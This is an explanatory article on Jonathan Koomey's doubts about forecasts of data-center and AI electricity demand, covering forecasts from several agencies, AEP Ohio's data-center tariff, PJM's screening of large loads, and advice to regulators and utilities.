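Koomey's limit was lower than LBNL's highest 2024 projection, that data centers' share of US electricity would grow to 2.7 times its 2023 level by 2028.

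Whether Koomey was right depends on actual consumption, and estimates of it are still rough. Smith and colleagues estimate that US data centers used 192 TWh in 2024, so a doubling would be 384 TWh. Adding the IEA's increase for 2025 gives roughly 230 TWh. Even the Energy Institute's estimate of 313 TWh for 2025, reported by Canary Media, is well below 384 TWh. At growth of 20 to 25 percent a year, close to the 2025 rise in grid power that S&P Global reported, US data centers would complete Koomey's doubling in 2027 or 2028. His forecast would be wrong if use kept rising quickly after that.

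Kann is in a better position. Smith and colleagues expect data centers' need for grid connections to grow by 22 percent a year from 2024 to 2030, more than tripling over that period.

### What forecasters expected in 2026

In most of the new US forecasts, data-center electricity use more than doubles. LBNL's central estimate for 2030 is 649 TWh, or 11.8 percent of US electricity, and even its low case is 521 TWh. The Electric Power Research Institute's *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026) gives a range of 9 to 17 percent for the same year. The research firm BloombergNEF expects about 12 percent in 2030 and 20 percent in 2035, according to Bu's *AI Data Center Power Demand Surges* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn.

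The IEA's global forecast is closer to what Koomey described. Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) reported that the agency expected consumption to rise from 485 TWh in 2025 to 950 TWh in 2030, and that its November outlook raised the 2030 figure to roughly 1,000 TWh. BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026) forecasts 2,354 TWh in 2035, nearly four times current use.

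| Forecast | Starting point | Forecast level | Approximate growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, Smith and colleagues | 192 TWh in 2024 | 521–843 TWh in 2030 | 2.7 to 4.4 times |
| US, EPRI | 4–5% of electricity | 9–17% in 2030 | 2 to 4 times (share) |
| US, BloombergNEF, reported by Bu | 5.9% of electricity | 20% in 2035 | 3.4 times (share) |
| World, IEA | 485 TWh in 2025 | 950 TWh in 2030 | 2 times |
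| World, BloombergNEF | current use | 2,354 TWh in 2035 | nearly 4 times |

Higher forecasts aren't evidence that Koomey was wrong, and some of the revisions even support his view that nobody can see that far ahead. BloombergNEF now expects US data centers to need 194 gigawatts in 2035. TechSpot's *Data centers on track to consume 20% of US power by 2035* (2026) noted that this was 83 percent more than BloombergNEF had forecast the previous December. A forecast that changes so much in about seven months is a poor basis for building a power plant.

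The forecasters also disagree with one another. In early 2025, the IEA used a similar method to Smith and colleagues but forecast roughly 430 TWh for the US, compared with their 649 TWh. Smith and colleagues attributed the gap to assumptions about how many servers and AI chips manufacturers would ship.

Koomey was still skeptical in his August 2026 slides. He predicted "impressive growth" in AI's electricity use in the near term but thought the conventional forecasts were probably at the high end of what might happen. He wanted planners to consider a wide range of scenarios, including some in which AI's electricity use eventually falls.

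On November 23, 2026, Meyer told listeners to Heatmap's Shift Key that he had concluded from interviewing Koomey in 2024 that there were rational reasons to doubt AI was about to become a major new user of energy. "How wrong I was," he said. He was faulting his own conclusion. He called the interview "really informative" and said the show should invite Koomey back. As evidence that he had been wrong, he cited the IEA's new forecast that computing's energy demand would double worldwide by 2030. Koomey had told Kann in 2025 that a doubling in the US wouldn't surprise him.

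## What he advises regulators and utilities to do

Since Koomey regards long-range forecasts as guesses, much of his advice is about keeping other customers from paying when a utility guesses wrong.

### Don't treat load growth as a crisis

"It's absolutely not a crisis," Koomey told The New Republic in December 2024. One danger of treating it as one is that a new coal or gas plant is likely to run for decades, even if the data centers that justified it never open. Two months later, St. John reported that utilities were planning to build or extend the life of nearly 20 gigawatts of gas plants and were delaying the closure of aging coal plants.

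The Pacific Northwest made this kind of mistake with nuclear power. Electricity demand there had grown by 7 percent a year for twenty years, which doubles demand every decade, and forecasters assumed the trend would continue. A public power agency in Washington State started building five nuclear plants. Demand fell far short of the forecasts after the energy shocks of the mid-1970s. The agency finished only one of the plants, and in 1983 it announced it couldn't repay $2.25 billion in bonds. Some customers in the region are still paying for reactors that never produced power, according to *Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

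Building too little can be worse than building too much. In August 2020, a heat wave pushed California's demand above what planners had prepared for, and nearly half a million people lost power. Arne Olson, of the consultancy Energy and Environmental Economics, explained on the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *Planning the Grid in an Age of Uncertain Demand Growth* why utilities usually prefer to overbuild. If demand keeps growing, a utility that built too much has only built too early. Building a $1 billion plant three years early costs about $225 million if capital costs 7 percent a year, but the utility loses the whole $1 billion if the demand never comes.

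Olson thought data centers had undermined this reasoning because each one is so large. A utility with a peak load of 5,000 MW that grows by 2 percent a year adds 100 MW, spread over thousands of customers, and its planners can predict that fairly well. A single 250-MW data center adds two and a half years' worth of growth, all of which depends on whether that one project opens.

"Not a crisis" is good advice against panic, but a utility can't use it to decide how much to build. When Shayle Kann objected on Catalyst that utilities plan 20 or 30 years ahead, Koomey agreed that they need long-term forecasts, but said that a utility that can't predict demand can still decide who will pay if its forecast is wrong.

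### Make data centers pay

"Nobody should be paying for this except the data centers," Koomey told St. John. He recommended that utilities charge data centers money up front and use take-or-pay contracts, which make a customer pay for a minimum amount of power even if it uses less. These terms protect existing customers if a data center closes or never opens. Koomey also expected them to improve forecasts because, he told Latitude Media, developers become "a lot more selective" when they have to pay real money. He cited Dominion, Virginia's main utility, as one that had learned to do this over 10 or 15 years.

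In March 2023, the utility AEP Ohio stopped signing agreements with new data centers in central Ohio because it wasn't sure the grid could supply them. It later received inquiries for more than 30,000 MW, about three times the highest total demand from its customers in recent years. In 2024 it proposed a special tariff, or set of rates and rules, for data centers.

Under the tariff, a new data center larger than 25 MW must pay for at least 85 percent of the capacity it has reserved, for up to 12 years, according to Power Magazine's *Regulator Approves AEP Ohio's Landmark Data Center Tariff*. A site that reserves 100 MW pays for 85 MW even if it uses only 50, and pays for what it uses if that is more than 85. The minimum rises over the first four years, while the site is filling up with servers.

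This makes it expensive to exaggerate demand. A developer that expects to need 50 MW but reserves 100 to be safe will pay for 35 MW it doesn't use. If it reserves 55 MW instead, its minimum is about 47 MW, so it pays only for what it uses. A developer that leaves early owes three years of payments, and one without strong credit has to post collateral equal to half its minimum charges, according to New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts 'right-sized load' as data center pipeline shrinks*.

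Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft filed a competing proposal in October 2024, with support from an Ohio manufacturers' group. They accepted minimum payments but wanted shorter contracts, a more flexible start-up period, and rules that applied to all very large electricity users. They also asked the state to investigate batteries and other measures that might relieve the grid faster than new lines. The Ohio Consumers' Counsel's *Data Centers in Ohio* (2026) argues that this plan would have shifted more costs onto households.

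In July 2025, the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio chose AEP Ohio's plan, saying it protected other customers from the cost of underused equipment, and ordered the utility to start connecting data centers again (PUCO, 2025). The technology companies still had a reasonable complaint that the plan singled out one industry. AEP Ohio's sister utility in Indiana had already agreed with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and consumer advocates on terms that applied to every large customer.

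Developers dropped most of the proposed projects once they had to pay for formal studies. They requested studies for only about 13,000 of the original 30,000 MW. By February 2026 they had signed contracts for 5,642 MW, less than a fifth of the original amount.

Koomey was right that charging money would drive away speculators, but the tariff improved planning less than the drop suggests. The manufacturers' president, quoted in The Marietta Times' *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working* (2026), said AEP had given the 30,000 MW figure to the media but had never used it as a planning forecast. It is also unclear how many of the missing projects were speculative and how many moved to another state.

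AEP Ohio had also signed contracts for 12,219 MW before the tariff took effect, which brings its total to 17,861 MW. According to its *Data Center Tariff* page, customers already under contract are exempt for now, so more than two-thirds of the data-center demand it had agreed to serve was outside the new rules when it reported the total. Even for new customers, a 12-year contract ends long before a utility recovers the cost of a transmission line, which takes several decades.

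Critics argue that the tariff may make matters worse. An expert witness for the manufacturers testified that it could cost customers several billion dollars, and the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *AEP Hits Record Earnings, Data Center Tariff Positions AEP for Even More* (2025) notes that AEP told investors minimum charges were raising its revenue. But higher revenue from data centers doesn't by itself mean higher bills for anyone else. The Buckeye Institute's *Undermining Ohio's Competitive Edge* (2026) makes a stronger objection, that the tariff encourages data centers to leave the grid and generate their own power. They can install a gas turbine in 12 to 18 months, but a grid connection can take four to five years. If many leave, they will pay nothing toward the grid, and Ohio will get more of the gas plants that Koomey hoped to avoid. However, the long wait for a connection would give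 them a reason to leave even without the tariff.

The manufacturers appealed to the Ohio Supreme Court, and in March 2026 the Consumers' Counsel filed a brief defending the tariff. In August 2026, Ohio's regulators went beyond the tariff and ordered AEP Ohio to buy power separately for data centers on its default rate when they increase their use, and to charge them the entire cost, as The Times Leader's *PUCO takes steps to limit data center power cost increase* (2026) reported. That should stop the data centers' growth from raising electricity prices for other customers on the same rate.

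Other states have adopted parts of the same approach. Georgia lets its largest utility charge new customers above 100 MW for the power plants and lines they need, under contracts of up to 15 years. Texas requires customers above 75 MW to help pay for their grid connections and to let the grid operator cut them off in an emergency.

### Check how committed each project is

Koomey wants utilities to check how far a project has progressed before they count it, because developers may ask several utilities about the same project. He and his colleagues welcomed that some utilities were already tightening their criteria and assigning different probabilities to projects at different stages.

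PJM, the largest US grid operator, whose territory includes Virginia and much of Ohio, now does something similar. It counts a project as firm only if the developer has made a service or construction commitment. Only firm projects can affect its capacity auction, in which it pays power plants to be available in a future year and passes the cost on to customers. PJM's *Load Forecast Report* (2026) explains that the forecast for later years also includes less certain projects but discounts their expected demand.

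In January 2026, PJM cut its forecast of peak demand by about 4 GW for the summer of 2027 and by 4.4 GW, or 2.6 percent, for 2028. Weeks earlier, expectations of booming demand had produced record prices at an auction. Closer screening of large customers accounted for about half of the reduction for summer 2026. Utility Dive reported that screening lowered that summer's forecast by 0.7 percent, while new economic and electric-vehicle forecasts lowered it by another 0.6 percent.

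PJM also raised its long-term forecast of annual growth in peak demand from 3.1 to 3.6 percent, and now expects a peak of about 222 GW in 2036. Koomey's advice helped most with forecasts for the next few years, for which developers have already signed contracts or failed to. Few developers will sign a contract now for a site opening in 2036, so forecasts for that year still depend on judgment.

A utility can also be too strict if it waits for signed contracts before it starts planning. A developer can build a data center in about a year, but a transmission line often takes ten, so the utility will be years late. PJM's compromise seems sensible. It requires firm commitments before a project can raise customers' bills through the auction, but it still considers less certain projects when it looks further ahead.

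Koomey's most recent advice on forecasts is in a guide for regulators that his firm published in March 2026 with GridLab, a nonprofit that provides technical advice on power grids. Koomey and his co-authors tell regulators to examine the assumptions behind any forecast of explosive growth in their region. They also warn against repeating "amazing factoids" about computing's electricity use without checking them independently. They estimate that data centers used about 1.5 percent of the world's electricity in 2024. That global figure is useful for correcting a headline, but it is little help to a regulator in Ohio, where one utility has agreed to serve data centers that could draw far more power than all its customers use now.

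Regulators can only examine assumptions that forecasters publish. The California Energy Commission's *Supporting Document for the 2025 IEPR Forecast* (2026) makes this easier by explaining how the commission converts data centers' connection requests into a forecast of peak demand and annual consumption. PJM's *Load Forecast Accuracy Report* (May 2026) compares its forecasts for large customers with the operating data it had. If PJM repeats the comparison, regulators will be able to see whether stricter screening makes the forecasts more accurate or just lower.

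### Collect better data and plan for several futures

In 2024 Koomey co-wrote a commentary in the journal Joule, *To better understand AI's growing energy use, analysts need a data revolution*. The United States has no complete public inventory of data centers and their electricity use, and until recently many utilities didn't track data centers as a separate group of customers. Koomey and colleagues pointed out in their 2025 study that only national or regional tracking of proposed projects could reveal how many are duplicates.

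Companies have commercial reasons to keep this information private. A developer that reveals where it wants to build may attract competitors or drive up the price of land. Regulators could avoid much of this problem by collecting the project lists in confidence and publishing only regional totals. That would remove duplicates, but demand for AI in ten years would still be uncertain.

Koomey recommends using scenarios to understand AI's effects on electricity use when the uncertainty is this deep. He described *Will AI accelerate or delay the race to net-zero emissions?* as an argument for this approach. He published the commentary in Nature in April 2024 with six co-authors, including Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz.

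In an invented example, a utility thinks data centers might add 200, 600 or 1,200 MW of demand. It will need the first 200 MW in all three cases, so it can start building that much now. It will need the next 400 MW in two of them, so it might get the permits and wait to order equipment. It can leave the last 600 MW until developers sign contracts. Planning only for the middle case would risk building 400 MW too much or 600 MW too little.

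Scenarios can give a false sense of precision too, because the number that call for a new power plant depends on which ones the analyst chose to write. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists suggests that a plant might be a safe bet if seven out of nine scenarios call for it, but adding three with low demand would make it seven out of twelve without any change in the world. A utility still has to judge how likely each scenario is and how much damage it would do.

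### Decide which computing is worth the electricity

Koomey told The New Republic that society should discuss the value of cryptocurrency, AI and computing in general, and that the conclusion would probably differ for each. He said some data centers might well be doing valuable work, but the public hadn't really considered which ones.

Utilities are badly placed to make this choice because they generally have to serve anyone who asks and pays. "Nobody wants to be seen as the electricity nanny," the energy lawyer Abe Silverman told St. John. When a North Dakota cooperative asked to charge cryptocurrency miners more than other large customers, federal regulators refused because the cooperative hadn't justified the difference. Regulators can more easily set terms according to financial risk. A miner can move its containers of computers to another state if power is cheaper there, and AEP Ohio's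 proposal required miners to post more collateral than other data centers.

State legislators have more freedom to judge what the computing is worth, and they already do so when they grant tax breaks. Georgia, for example, exempts qualifying data-center equipment from all sales tax. By June 2026 at least nine states had considered repealing their incentives for data centers, and New York was considering a one-year ban on building large ones. Koomey wanted people to consider different uses separately, but a ban would treat a hospital's computers and a bitcoin mine alike if both were large enough. Legislators could distinguish between uses by limiting tax breaks to particular ones, but many data centers run many kinds of work for thousands of customers, and their owners may not know what most of it is for.
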